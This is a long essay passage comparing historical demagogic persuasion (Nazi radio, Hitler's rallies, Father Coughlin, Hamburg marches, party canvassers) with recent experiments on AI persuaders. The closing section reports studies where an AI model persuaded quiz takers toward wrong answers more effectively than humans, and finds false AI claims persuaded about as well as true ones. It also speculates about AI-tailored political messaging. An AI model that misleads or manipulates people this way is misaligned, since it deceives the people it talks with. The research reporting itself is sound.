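It's harder to say how much of the March gain was due to Hitler's speeches. He gave 16 on the radio in those five weeks, having had no access to it before, but his government also took rival parties off the air. Some listeners may have moved towards the Nazis because they no longer heard the case against them. Meanwhile, the government was arresting Communist leaders and Nazis were attacking their opponents' meetings. Comparing districts with good and poor reception accounts for this repression only if it was about equally severe in both.

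The dull government programmes of 1930 also had a higher persuasion rate than the Nazi broadcasts of 1933, at 36.8 percent against 8.9 percent in a table compiled by the economist Wang. The earlier broadcasts had far longer to work, and the Nazi campaign was aimed mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. Still, the figures suggest that a monopoly on radio may matter more than a speaker's skill. If so, a company would gain more influence by owning the only chatbot people use than by owning the most eloquent of several.

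Adena and colleagues also studied how Nazi radio under the dictatorship affected antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938, and deportations of Jews before 1942, many of which followed denunciations by neighbours. On average, better radio reception meant more of both. The effect was strongest in towns with a long history of antisemitism, which the team identified partly from attacks on Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50. In towns that had had a Jewish community but no such history, better reception meant fewer letters and deportations.

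This backfire helps to separate persuasion from coordination. Propaganda might increase denunciations by making people hate Jews, or by showing people who already hated them that the state would approve. If it only showed approval, it should have had no effect in tolerant towns. Denunciations fell there, so at least some listeners must have changed their attitude to the regime or its victims in response to what they heard. In the hostile towns, where denunciations rose, the propaganda could have changed minds, shown approval or both, and we can't tell from the backfire elsewhere how much it did of each.

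### Father Coughlin

Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, is a better test of one person's influence, because he had no party or state behind him when he became famous. *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021) puts his weekly audience at 30 million. He mixed attacks on bankers and Communists with antisemitism and sympathy for fascism. In 1933 he supported President Franklin Roosevelt, and two-thirds of his on-air references to the president were favourable. By 1936 almost 80 percent were hostile and none were favourable.

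Wang also used radio reception, but compared counties that would have equally good reception on flat ground. Hills between a transmitter and a county weaken the signal, so actual reception in these counties can be quite different. This comparison removes most of the difference between places near big cities and places far from them. A signal one standard deviation stronger (a typical difference between counties) cut Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by 2.4 percentage points.

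To turn this into a persuasion rate, Wang needed to know how many extra people listened where the signal was stronger. A Gallup poll from 1938 asked people whether they had listened regularly before the 1936 election, and the same increase in signal went with a rise of 12.1 percentage points in regular listening. Wang also predicted that Roosevelt would have won 70.7 percent of the vote in these counties, all outside the South, if Coughlin had not been on air. The rate is then

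$$\frac{2.4}{12.1 \times 0.707} \approx 28\%$$

In other words, of every 100 regular listeners who would otherwise have voted for Roosevelt, about 28 didn't. In heavily Catholic counties the figure was 38. Most estimates for newspapers and television are lower, such as about 12 percent for Fox News in the late 1990s.

The 28 percent estimate has a standard error of 8.9 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 46 percent. The inputs also do not fit together very well. Roosevelt won 58.4 percent of the vote in these counties, 12 points below the prediction for a world without Coughlin. But about 30 percent of people there listened regularly, and if 28 percent of Roosevelt's supporters among them had deserted him, he would have lost only 6 points. Either the prediction is too high, or Coughlin also influenced people who tuned in occasionally or heard about the programme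 from friends. In the second case, attributing the whole effect to regular listeners exaggerates how persuasive he was to each of them.

Coughlin was much better at turning people against Roosevelt than at winning votes for William Lemke, the candidate of a new party Coughlin had helped to found. In a county with an average share of Catholics, the stronger signal lowered Roosevelt's vote share by 2.2 points and raised that of the Republican, Alf Landon, by 2.0. Lemke gained 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero, though he did better where there were more Catholics.

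The broadcasts may also have helped people to organise. By 1940, cities with a stronger Coughlin signal were about 10 percentage points more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation. Only 6 percent of all the cities studied had one. Wang found no such pattern in 1934 for an earlier pro-Nazi group, the Friends of New Germany, so the signal probably wasn't just strongest where such groups were already common.

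Coughlin also shows that a broadcaster can build something like a relationship with listeners. The novelist Wallace Stegner heard "confidential intimacy" in his voice, and millions of people tuned in every week for years. At the height of his fame he received more than 10,000 letters a day and needed over a hundred clerks to process them. An AI could make each person feel personally addressed, as Coughlin did, and could also answer every letter. In the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang suggests that more frequent contact through social media could make a modern Coughlin more effective, though this is a guess.

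### The Hamburg marches

A march has even less room for argument than a speech, since most spectators only see men in uniform go by. On 17 and 20 April 1932, the Nazis held two large marches through Hamburg, with about 13,000 participants in all. In *Going Viral*, Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the routes from police files and newspapers. They used the city's address book to locate 400,000 households, assigned each to its polling station, and calculated what share of each station's households lived within 200 metres of a march.

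Hamburg voted in both rounds of the presidential election in the five weeks before the marches and three more times in the eleven months after them, so researchers could compare results before and after. Before the marches, support for the Nazis was growing no faster near the routes than elsewhere. Afterwards, the party's vote share was about 1 percentage point higher at polling stations where every household lived near a route than at stations where none did, with a probable range of 0.5 to 1.6. The Nazi vote across the city rose by an average of 5.6 points, so the marches added modestly to an already strong trend. Turnout didn't change, which suggests that the party won people over rather than getting more of its supporters to the polls.

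The average effect combines opposite reactions: the marches helped the Nazis where they already had more than about 29 percent of the vote and tended to hurt them where they had less. Among polling stations that had given the party 35 to 40 percent in April, 77 percent of those near a route passed 40 percent in July, compared with 66 percent of the others. Among stations that had started at 15 to 20 percent, 38 percent of those near a route passed 20 percent, compared with 44 percent of the others. Residents of lower-middle-class streets responded well to the marches and those of working-class streets responded badly, which left the city more polarised.

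The backlash in Hamburg and in the radio study suggests a possible advantage for one-to-one AI. Marches and radio speeches reach opponents as well as supporters. An AI that could tell how someone was likely to react could show the party's militant side only to people who would like it. Even if it persuaded those people no better than a march, it would avoid driving the others away. Experiments on tailoring can test whether AI predicts individual reactions well enough to do this.

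Caprettini and colleagues also asked whether the effect spread to people who had not seen the marches. They used records of the 1918 influenza epidemic to measure contact between neighbourhoods. If deaths in two neighbourhoods rose and fell on the same days, their residents had probably been mixing. In 1932, neighbourhoods with such ties to the march routes also swung towards the Nazis, especially if the areas they were tied to had done so. The team estimated that social ties accounted for about a third of the marches' total effect in July and about half by November.

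This part of the study needs more caution because neighbourhoods that share an epidemic also tend to have similar residents, who might have turned to the Nazis at the same time for economic reasons. The team tested this by simulating 500 sets of alternative routes through the same city and adjusting for each neighbourhood's average exposure across them. The result held, but flu deaths are a very indirect measure of political conversation.

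If the finding is right, Selb and Munzert may have underestimated the effect of the rallies. They excluded nearby counties from their comparisons, but a spectator may pass on his enthusiasm to a cousin or business partner a hundred kilometres away. Caprettini and colleagues also worked with much smaller areas. An effect confined to streets within 200 metres of a route would be easy to miss in a county with 40,000 voters, and gains in one district could cancel losses in another.

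The marches' direct effect also lasted more than ten months, whereas most of the AI's effect in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had faded by the follow-up. The march study measured votes in a neighbourhood and the AI study measured one person's answers about a policy, so the contrast may not mean much. But people who watched the same march can keep talking about it with each other, whereas someone who chatted privately with an AI may never mention it.

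### Banning a speaker

A demagogue who depends on his own voice is easy to silence, at least for a while. Hitler left prison at the end of 1924, after serving part of a sentence for a failed coup, and gave an inflammatory speech in Munich on 27 February 1925. According to Selb and Munzert, the authorities immediately cancelled his next five appearances, and on 9 March the Bavarian cabinet banned him from speaking in public for two years. Prussia, Saxony, Hamburg and several other states did the same, though the party remained legal.

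Police reports describe falling attendance at Nazi meetings while the bans on Hitler's public speaking were in force, and the party did badly in several state elections. Officials concluded that Hitler was no longer a threat. Saxony lifted its ban in January 1927 and Bavaria in March, but Prussia, the largest state, waited until November 1928.

Hitler's return to public speaking did not bring the Nazis quick electoral success. In May 1928, more than a year after Bavaria lifted its ban on his speeches, the party won just 12 seats in the national parliament. Facing History gives its later totals as 107 in 1930, 230 in July 1932 and 196 that November. The surge began only after the party's campaign against war reparations in 1929 and the start of the Depression, so the end of the bans alone does not easily explain it. The bans may have weakened the party when it was already weak, and by the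 time a ban might have mattered more, Hitler was free to speak. This is hard to test because the Nazis had not run under their own name in the 1924 elections, which leaves no good baseline for comparing states that lifted the ban early with those that waited.

Authorities also restricted marches. Hamburg allowed the two marches of April 1932 in a gap between bans, then banned marches again before the July election. Neighbouring Altona was under Prussian authority, and a march there by 7,000 Nazi storm troopers in July ended in a gun battle that killed 18 people.

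The Nazis' exclusion from radio lasted longer than the speaking bans, and there is better evidence about it. According to Adena and colleagues, stations gave airtime in the 1930 campaign to all the major parties except the Nazis and the Communists. In the 1932 presidential campaign, only Hindenburg could speak on air. Nazi representatives appeared on air three times before that year's July election, when Chancellor Franz von Papen was seeking better relations with the party, but not at all before the November election. The estimated 4.1 points by which radio reduced the Nazi vote share in 1930 reflect both the party's absence from the air and the government's presence on it, so we can't tell how much the exclusion achieved alone.

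The policy also had a serious flaw, because it created a centralised system for broadcasting the government's views, which Hitler then took over. In the second half of 1932, the government brought the regional stations under the control of the Interior Ministry and ordered them to carry a daily programme for ministers. Hitler became chancellor a few months later, and in the next five weeks Nazi officials appeared on air 28 times, compared with four times in the previous ten years.

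American broadcasters removed Coughlin without a government takeover. In 1939 their national association adopted rules that led stations to stop selling him airtime, and he soon lost his audience. Wang found that places which had heard more of him remained less favourable to Roosevelt afterwards, so taking him off the air did not undo the persuasion that had already happened.

Governments could enforce these limits because the limits applied to one man on a stage or a few dozen transmitters, and anyone could see or hear a breach. A government could order an AI company to stop its chatbot from promoting a candidate, but it would struggle to check millions of private conversations. If it built a system to control chatbots' answers about politics, the next government would inherit that system, as Hitler inherited control of the radio.

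### Small effects and a large result

The estimated effects range from about zero for most of Hitler's visits to 4 points for radio in 1930, while the Nazi vote rose by about 35 points in four years. So speeches, marches and broadcasts, at least as measured in these studies, can't explain most of the rise. Selb and Munzert point instead to mass unemployment, weak institutions and the public's loss of faith in the established parties.

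But these comparisons miss any influence that reached everyone equally. If Hitler's leadership made the party more attractive in every town in Germany, support would have risen in visited and unvisited counties alike, and the difference between them would not show his effect. The studies can estimate what one more rally or a stronger radio signal achieved, but not how much the demagogue mattered overall. County election returns also can't show whether the people who changed their votes had attended a rally.

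A small effect can also matter a great deal in a close election. In March 1933 the Nazis won 43.9 percent of the vote and their nationalist coalition partner about 8 percent, which together made a narrow majority. Without the 2.9 points from radio, the coalition might have fallen just short, unless some of those voters had chosen the partner instead. But Hitler was already chancellor and could use the police against his opponents, so losing the majority might not have stopped him.

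Hitler needed more than votes to become chancellor. He had lost the 1932 presidential election by 16 points, and that November his party's share of the vote fell from 37 percent to 33. It still had the most seats, which made it hard to govern without him, but President Hindenburg had refused to appoint him that summer, when the party was stronger. Years of rallies had made Hitler impossible to ignore, but he became chancellor only after a few conservative advisers privately persuaded Hindenburg to appoint him in January 1933.

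## Party speakers, local organisers and canvassers

Most Germans who had face-to-face contact with the Nazi Party met people such as travelling speakers or neighbours from the gymnastics club, rather than Hitler. By January 1933 the party had 850,000 members, and hundreds of thousands of them campaigned for it.

### A correspondence course for speakers

Early in 1927 the party had 209 official speakers, according to a party guide to propaganda (German Propaganda Archive, 1927). Only 59 could speak anywhere in Germany, and the rest had to stay within their own *Gau*, or party region. A new speaker needed a certificate of good character, a detailed biography and his regional leader's assurance that he could speak well, and only party headquarters could approve him.

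From 1928 a Nazi official named Fritz Reinhardt taught public speaking by post, and by 1933 he had trained 6,000 people. Training a speaker this way cost the party less than printing a poster. *Mail-order Demagogues* (O Broin, 2016) argues that more voters heard Reinhardt's promises than those of any other Nazi, including Hitler. Reinhardt forbade his students to learn by rote. They had to master his reasoning and then put it into their own dialect, with local issues as examples. The course material described in the paper is evidence against the view of earlier historians, who had dismissed the course as drilling in stock phrases.

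Police were watching the Nazis' speakers, and in May 1930 the Prussian Ministry of the Interior (1930) reported that those who proved themselves got a contract for at least 30 speeches over eight months. They were paid 20 marks or more an evening, plus expenses. Audiences of 1,000 to 5,000 were a daily occurrence in the bigger towns. Some speakers had a car and worked through a whole district, while propaganda squads stayed in one place for several days and put on concerts and sports days. The minister was a Social Democrat and had no reason to flatter the Nazis, though he may have wanted to alarm his colleagues.

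There is some evidence that this activity won votes. Selb and Munzert, who found little effect from Hitler's own speeches, cite two older studies of local party events, one covering Hesse in 1930–31 and one based on a national newspaper's reports before the 1930 election. Both found that the Nazi vote rose more where the party had been more active. But organisers may have held more meetings where support was already growing, and neither study accounted for this as carefully as Selb and Munzert did for Hitler's visits.

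### How far the message varied

"One message for many" fairly describes what Hitler said he wanted. The 1927 guide opens with passages from *Mein Kampf*, his political autobiography, in which he insists that propaganda should keep to a few themes and "repeat them incessantly". But the guide later instructs organisers to pick a topic that will draw the particular group they are after, and to brief the speaker on local politics before the meeting. Stark's *Modern Political Propaganda* (1930), a pamphlet for party workers in large cities, explained that propaganda there had to differ from propaganda in the countryside. The Prussian ministry also observed that regional headquarters matched speaker and subject to the local economy, and that rural audiences mainly heard about economic matters.

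According to a United States Holocaust Memorial Museum exhibit on Google Arts & Culture, the party also did its own research into the hopes and fears of manual and office workers, the middle class, women, farmers and young people, and used it to write its election messages.

Surviving leaflets show how the party appealed to different groups in print. *Hindenburgwähler!* (Western Michigan University Libraries, 1932), a leaflet from that year's presidential election, appealed to Social Democrats, supporters of the Catholic Centre Party, mothers, farmers, civil servants, war victims, the unemployed and pensioners, among others. Another leaflet, from that July, assured trade unionists, civil servants and the unemployed that the party was working for them and not for big business (Western Michigan University Libraries, 1932). Because each leaflet addressed several groups, a farmer could read what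 the party was telling civil servants, so contradictions were riskier in print than in a village hall speech.

The party varied its message by occupation and place. This was an early form of microtargeting, much coarser than what an AI could attempt with data on each listener.

Listeners could also reply. The 1927 guide called for a monthly discussion evening, where members brought undecided guests and argued with them. It told speakers that these evenings often helped the movement more than public meetings did, though they were less prestigious.

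In January 1933 the party sent speakers from door to door before a state election in Lippe. Gutterer (1933), in *New Methods of Propaganda*, called them "missionaries". They started by asking about the household's economic situation and gradually turned to politics. Gutterer wanted speakers who were good with farmers to visit farmers, and others to visit workers. He estimated that a visit took 10 to 30 minutes and that one man could visit 15 to 20 families a day.

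At that pace, about 17,000 to 22,000 missionaries working every day could have visited 10 million families in a month. That was only 2 or 3 percent of the party's members.

Gutterer's evidence that the visits succeeded is weak. It comes mostly from the missionaries, and he was promoting the scheme partly as a way to employ speakers who had no income between elections. He also reported that many of the people they visited bought tickets to hear Hitler. If so, the personal contact served to draw an audience for speeches to a crowd.

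### Clubs and party membership

A fellow choir member may have had years to earn the hearing that a stranger at the door must earn in a few minutes. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) tested whether the Nazis grew faster in towns where people had more ties through clubs such as choirs. The title plays on *Bowling Alone*, the political scientist Robert Putnam's book about the decline of American community life, which treats clubs as good for democracy.

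The team contacted local archives across Germany for 1920s city directories, which listed local clubs. They found usable directories for 229 towns and cities and counted 22,127 associations, leaving out political and religious groups. Sports clubs, choirs, gymnastics clubs and animal breeders' societies made up over 45 percent of the total. The team then matched the towns to a random sample of Nazi membership cards, which included 9,169 people who had joined in those towns between 1925 and January 1933.

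In towns with more clubs per head than the median, about 35 in every 1,000 inhabitants joined the party over those years, 27 percent more than the roughly 28 in other towns. The link held when the team controlled for population and for the shares of Catholics and manual workers, all of which affected both club life and support for the Nazis. In an average city of 70,000 people, with about 2,000 new party members, having twice as many clubs was associated with roughly 312 more new members.

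Satyanath and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked separately at clubs with no military or nationalist purpose, such as chess, hiking and music clubs. This makes it less likely that the clubs were just full of nationalists who would have joined the Nazi Party anyway. They also looked back to the revolution of 1848, when German democrats won more freedom to form associations. Towns with more clubs in the 1860s still tended to have more in the 1920s, and these older differences also predicted Nazi membership. A town's enthusiasm for democratic clubs in 1848 seems unlikely to have made it sympathetic to Hitler eighty years later, except through the clubs it still had in the 1920s.

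When the team compared towns only within the same German state, the estimate for all clubs fell by about half and was only marginally distinguishable from zero. In states with more stable governments, club density had no connection with party entry, which suggests that personal networks spread the Nazi message mainly where government was less stable.

Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg who had belonged to two gymnastics clubs since 1904, joined the Nazi Party in 1929 and recruited many fellow club members. Another man had thought of the Nazis as criminals until he found out that a calm, quiet colleague he greatly respected was one of their local leaders. Bernhard Rust, the party's leader in Hanover, made recruitment through personal ties systematic. He told branch leaders to examine each member's relatives and colleagues and assign canvassing tasks accordingly.

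Towns with more clubs also had more Nazi votes in 1928, 1930 and 1933. Hitler's speeches can't easily explain this, because he spoke less often, relative to population, in towns with many clubs. Satyanath and colleagues found that social ties mattered most while the party was small. An unknown movement needs someone to vouch for it, and the same would be true of an AI promoting a little-known politician.

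### What delegation costs

Using followers to spread a message takes money and effort. At the minimum rate in the Prussian ministry's report, 1,000 contracted speakers would have cost 600,000 marks in fees over eight months, before expenses. Gutterer's missionaries needed free room and board from local branches. Followers also lose enthusiasm. Gutterer admitted that Hitler's failure to take power in August 1932 and years of paying dues had dampened it.

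The historian Robert Gellately writes in *Hitler's true believers* (2020) that Reinhardt and Heinrich Himmler, then working in propaganda, wanted to use the speakers' school to control what speakers said. They had only partial success, to judge by a satirical article in the party's monthly for propagandists (German Propaganda Archive, 1931). Its narrator is a speaker who arrives minutes before the meeting, strays from the topic, fills the time with jokes and complaints, and forgets to ask anyone to join. He then stays on to reorganise the local branch to his own taste. Satire exaggerates, but the joke depended on readers having met such people. In late 1932 the same magazine was still criticising many of the party's propagandists (*Anti-Marxist Propaganda Methods*, German Propaganda Archive, 1932).

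Senior followers can disagree about which voters to court. In the autumn of 1932 Joseph Goebbels attacked the Papen government as a "small feudal clique". Rudolf Hess, another of Hitler's deputies, warned in a memorandum that such attacks could drive away middle-class voters (*Rudolf Hess Warns against Alienating the Middle Classes*, 1932).

A leader's lieutenants may also leave. Gregor Strasser, who chaired the propaganda committee in 1927, broke with Hitler in December 1932 and resigned his party offices. An ally with his own audience is even more dangerous, as Roosevelt found when Coughlin turned against him.

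Copies of one AI system would avoid much of this. The operator trains the model once and can give every copy new instructions overnight. The copies don't tire between elections, and they wouldn't leave to pursue careers in a rival party. An operator could also read transcripts of their conversations to learn which promises people like, whereas the Nazis had to rely on gossip from shops and clubs.

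But uniformity also has dangers. A fault in the model can turn up in a million conversations before anyone notices, whereas a bad speaker spoils only one meeting. One leaked set of instructions can expose the whole campaign. And a politician who rents the AI from a company gives that company great power over the campaign, because it can withdraw all the copies at once.

Human followers can also pay dues, vote and turn up in person, which chatbots cannot do. At Nazi meetings, according to a contemporary account in the Jewish Virtual Library, storm troopers arrived by bicycle and truck, helped to fill the hall, protected the speaker and stopped anyone from contradicting him. By 1932 there were so many of them that a German army war game indicated that they had a good chance of defeating the regular forces in a civil war. Their strength helped the party bargain for power without a majority.

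### Canvassers in modern elections

Modern campaigns offer firmer evidence, because they can choose at random whom to contact. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such field experiments on American campaigns and added nine of their own. In both sets, the average effect of contact on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero.

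Few precise studies had tested face-to-face conversation before Kalla and Broockman ran nine experiments in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a national organisation that sends canvassers to people's doors. These experiments increased the statistical evidence on personal contact more than tenfold. Nearly all of them found no effect on the vote by election day.

Kalla and Broockman think this is because, by the last weeks of a campaign, voters have already heard the arguments they care to remember, and most need only the party label beside each candidate's name to decide. The other side's canvassers didn't cancel the effect out, since an opposing campaign couldn't have known who was in the treatment group and so had no way to reply to those voters alone.

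Timing made a difference. Contact many months before an election often did change people's stated choice when researchers asked straight afterwards. But the effect faded before election day, and when campaigns tried the same methods again closer to the vote, they usually no longer worked even at first. Barnes's idea that a persuader could keep renewing a fading effect looks weaker in this light, at least for choices between party candidates. (Her companion bot would be a trusted presence, however, and these canvassers were strangers.)

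Campaign contact did persuade people in primaries, where all the candidates belong to one party, and in votes on ballot measures, which carry no party labels. It could also work in a general election when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side worked hard to find voters who might switch because of them.

Those voters are hard to identify in advance, so Working America ran large experiments early in the campaign to see which groups responded, and then concentrated on those groups. In a briefing for campaigns, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. An AI service with millions of conversations could run such experiments all the time, which may prove more useful to a campaign than greater eloquence. But experiments help only if there are persuadable groups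 to find, and Kalla and Broockman found them in only some elections.

Personal contact is better at getting supporters to the polls, as the New Haven canvassing experiment showed.

### Ten minutes on a doorstep in Miami

The average effect of zero is for one kind of conversation. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested another kind, which campaigners call deep canvassing. Miami-Dade County had recently banned discrimination against transgender people, and two gay and transgender rights organisations feared a backlash. They sent 56 canvassers, most of them not transgender, to have roughly ten-minute conversations with voters.

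The canvassers spent much of that time asking questions. They invited each voter to explain their views and showed a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked about a time when someone had judged the voter for being different, and encouraged the voter to see how this resembled what transgender people go through. At the end they asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind.

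To measure the effect without revealing their purpose, the researchers first recruited 1,825 registered voters for a seemingly unrelated series of opinion surveys. They randomly assigned half to the conversation and half to a chat about recycling. Of these voters, 501 came to the door, and between 385 and 429 of them answered each of four follow-up surveys, the last after three months.

The conversations made people about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a "feeling thermometer", a standard survey scale. By comparison, American attitudes to gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The change lasted for at least three months among both Democrats and Republicans, and both first-time and experienced canvassers were effective.

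The effect on support for the law was less clear. The groups did not differ in the first two surveys. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know what "transgender" meant, so they defined it in the question from the third survey on. People who had had the conversation were then 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3. Everyone then watched an advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but the gap between them remained. By three months the advertisement's effect had worn off, and the gap was 0.30 points. These later differences are only just distinguishable from chance.

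The trial was especially important because *Science* had retracted an earlier article that reported lasting effects from the same Los Angeles organisation's canvassing on gay marriage. But the conversations combined questions, a personal story, a video and the courtesy of listening, so the trial can't show which part produced the effect. A chatbot could copy the asking and listening if those are what matter, but it couldn't copy the trouble a volunteer took to come to someone's door, which may be why people responded.

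The contrast with the election experiments suggests that a stranger has more influence over how people see a subject they have thought little about than over a choice they make by party. A politician who can't talk voters out of their party just before an election might still change how they feel about a minority months earlier, and make that the issue of the campaign. But the Miami canvassers were trying to reduce prejudice, and their success doesn't show whether a friendly ten-minute conversation could increase it.

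## Experiments comparing AI with human persuaders

The canvassing trials compared human persuaders with no persuasion. To find out whether AI would have done better, researchers have to randomly assign similar people to a human or an AI persuader. Experiments that do this use typed chat instead of doorstep conversations, and their results have moved in AI's favour over the past few years.

### From a draw to a lead

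*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a review in which Huang and Wang combined 121 early experiments with a total of 53,977 participants. AI and human persuaders did about equally well at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing intentions. Some of the AI systems only delivered a message, as an AI newscaster does.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared language models directly with human persuaders. Across 17,422 participants, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call even a difference of 0.2 small, and chance could easily explain the difference found here.

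The average combines the earliest studies, in which AI tended to do slightly worse than people, with later ones that brought it level. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and more than half of their comparisons used a single written message, so the AI could not respond to anyone. AI did better in conversations when they considered the model, topic and format together, but twelve results are too few to separate the effects of that many factors.

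One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), offered money to both the human persuaders and the people they were trying to persuade. People took a ten-question quiz while a partner in a chat window pushed them towards one of two answers. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting.

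Quiz takers chose the answer promoted by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 67.5 percent of questions, compared with 59.9 percent for human persuaders. Claude's lead was larger when the task was to mislead. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 46 percent of the time when Claude promoted it and 35 percent when a person did. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not clearly more persuasive than people overall.

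Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the last. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude promoted the wrong answer. Some quiz takers stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, and afterwards they followed its advice 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. So an AI that misleads people about things they know can lose influence within minutes. Barnes's trusted assistant avoids this problem by being right about everything its users can check.

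### Champions and professionals

Hackenburg and colleagues looked for people who could persuade better than AI. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which 295 human persuaders and several leading AI models tried to persuade 6,923 people. The team didn't tell these people whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Three experiments measured opinions on ten British policy proposals, and the fourth measured donations to charity.

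The human persuaders came from four groups. The first was 132 ordinary people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. To find more talented amateurs, the team held a four-round persuasion tournament for 1,154 Prolific workers and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI. The third group was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters also got to choose the proposals everyone would argue about. Finally, the team hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

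| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice, 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | £30 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
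| Professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

(AI did about a point better than its overall average in the experiment with the coached debaters, which is why the last two columns add up to more in that row.)

The skilled groups also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters earned a bonus for each conversation, which increased as they came closer to matching AI. Given these incentives, a lack of effort probably doesn't explain why the skilled groups lost.

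When the team estimated each human persuader's effect separately, even the best, a coached debater, reached only 9.9 points, 4 points less than AI. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

In 71 percent of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. Deep canvassers use similar methods, but here these conversations were no more persuasive than those led by facts. This counts against the idea that human persuaders did worse than AI only because they relied on facts. It isn't a fair test of the Miami approach, though, because the persuaders chose their own methods and were typing to a stranger.

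AI's persuasive effect was about 1.6 times that of an elite debater. That is a large difference in skill, but the difference in reach could be far larger. An AI that held 10 million conversations in a year would have about 400 times as many as a leader working alone.

### Bandwidth inside a conversation

AI can hold many conversations at once, and it can also write more and reply faster in each one. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while AI's averaged 294 words and began in under a second. To test whether this difference explained AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues first tried to improve the humans' performance and then slowed the AI down.

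For the first test, 43 debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person. They could also look up what AI would have written in their place at any point in an old conversation. Afterwards their messages were 19 percent longer and they made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation. Their effect on opinion rose by just 1 point, which could be chance.

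For the second test, the team made the AI write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a probable range of −1.7 to +1.6. The slowed AI kept people talking for as many turns as the normal version did, so the normal version's lead didn't come from holding people's attention longer.

A political party can't easily solve this problem by recruiting. Ten thousand followers can hold ten thousand conversations at once, but each of them still types slowly. The experiment didn't let its human persuaders paste in prepared answers or start typing before the other person had replied. A well-organised party that gave its followers good prepared answers might therefore close part of the gap.

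The team shortened the AI's messages and lengthened the wait together, so the test doesn't show which change did more to reduce the AI's effect. The slowed AI also didn't exactly match the debaters. Its conversations were longer, at 6.4 turns versus 4.7, so it wrote more words per conversation, roughly 350 versus 280. The normal AI wrote about 1,900.

### Counting claims

Longer messages leave room for more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to count the checkable claims in each conversation. The normal AI made about 37 and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 combinations of experiment and persuader, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. After the team adjusted for the number of claims, the gap between AI and people was no longer distinguishable from zero.

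People's ratings of their partners are consistent with this. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by about half as much.

However, the team never varied the number of claims on its own, and a persuader who makes more claims may also be better informed or quicker to answer an objection. Even if the claims themselves persuade people, they could do so in several ways. Each might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without thinking about any item on it.

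The coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which is another reason for doubt. The reported gain from coaching implies that the debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, well under half as many as the slowed AI. Their claims may therefore have been more persuasive, on average, than the AI's.

False claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up. But in the quiz, people often knew the answer and trusted Claude less after it argued against them. Few voters know policy well enough to react this way, so a demagogue might lose little by using an AI that invents its evidence, at least until someone else exposes it.

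### Candidates and ballot measures

All ten British proposals concerned policies, but a demagogue also needs votes. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on AI persuasion in three national elections. Participants rated their preference between the two main candidates from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI that argued for one of them, and rated it again. They knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

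The experiments had no human persuaders, so the team compared people who had talked to rival AIs. The table shows the difference between the two sides' average final ratings.

| Election | Participants | Gap (points) | Gap when AI had to avoid facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

The gap between the results of two opposing AIs is larger than the effect of either one alone. If they were equally effective, each moved people by half the gap, about 1.5 points in the United States and 5 in the other two countries. Those shifts are much smaller than the 13 points on British policies, which were measured against a neutral chat. David Rand, a member of the team, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect", though larger than he would expect from campaign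 advertisements.

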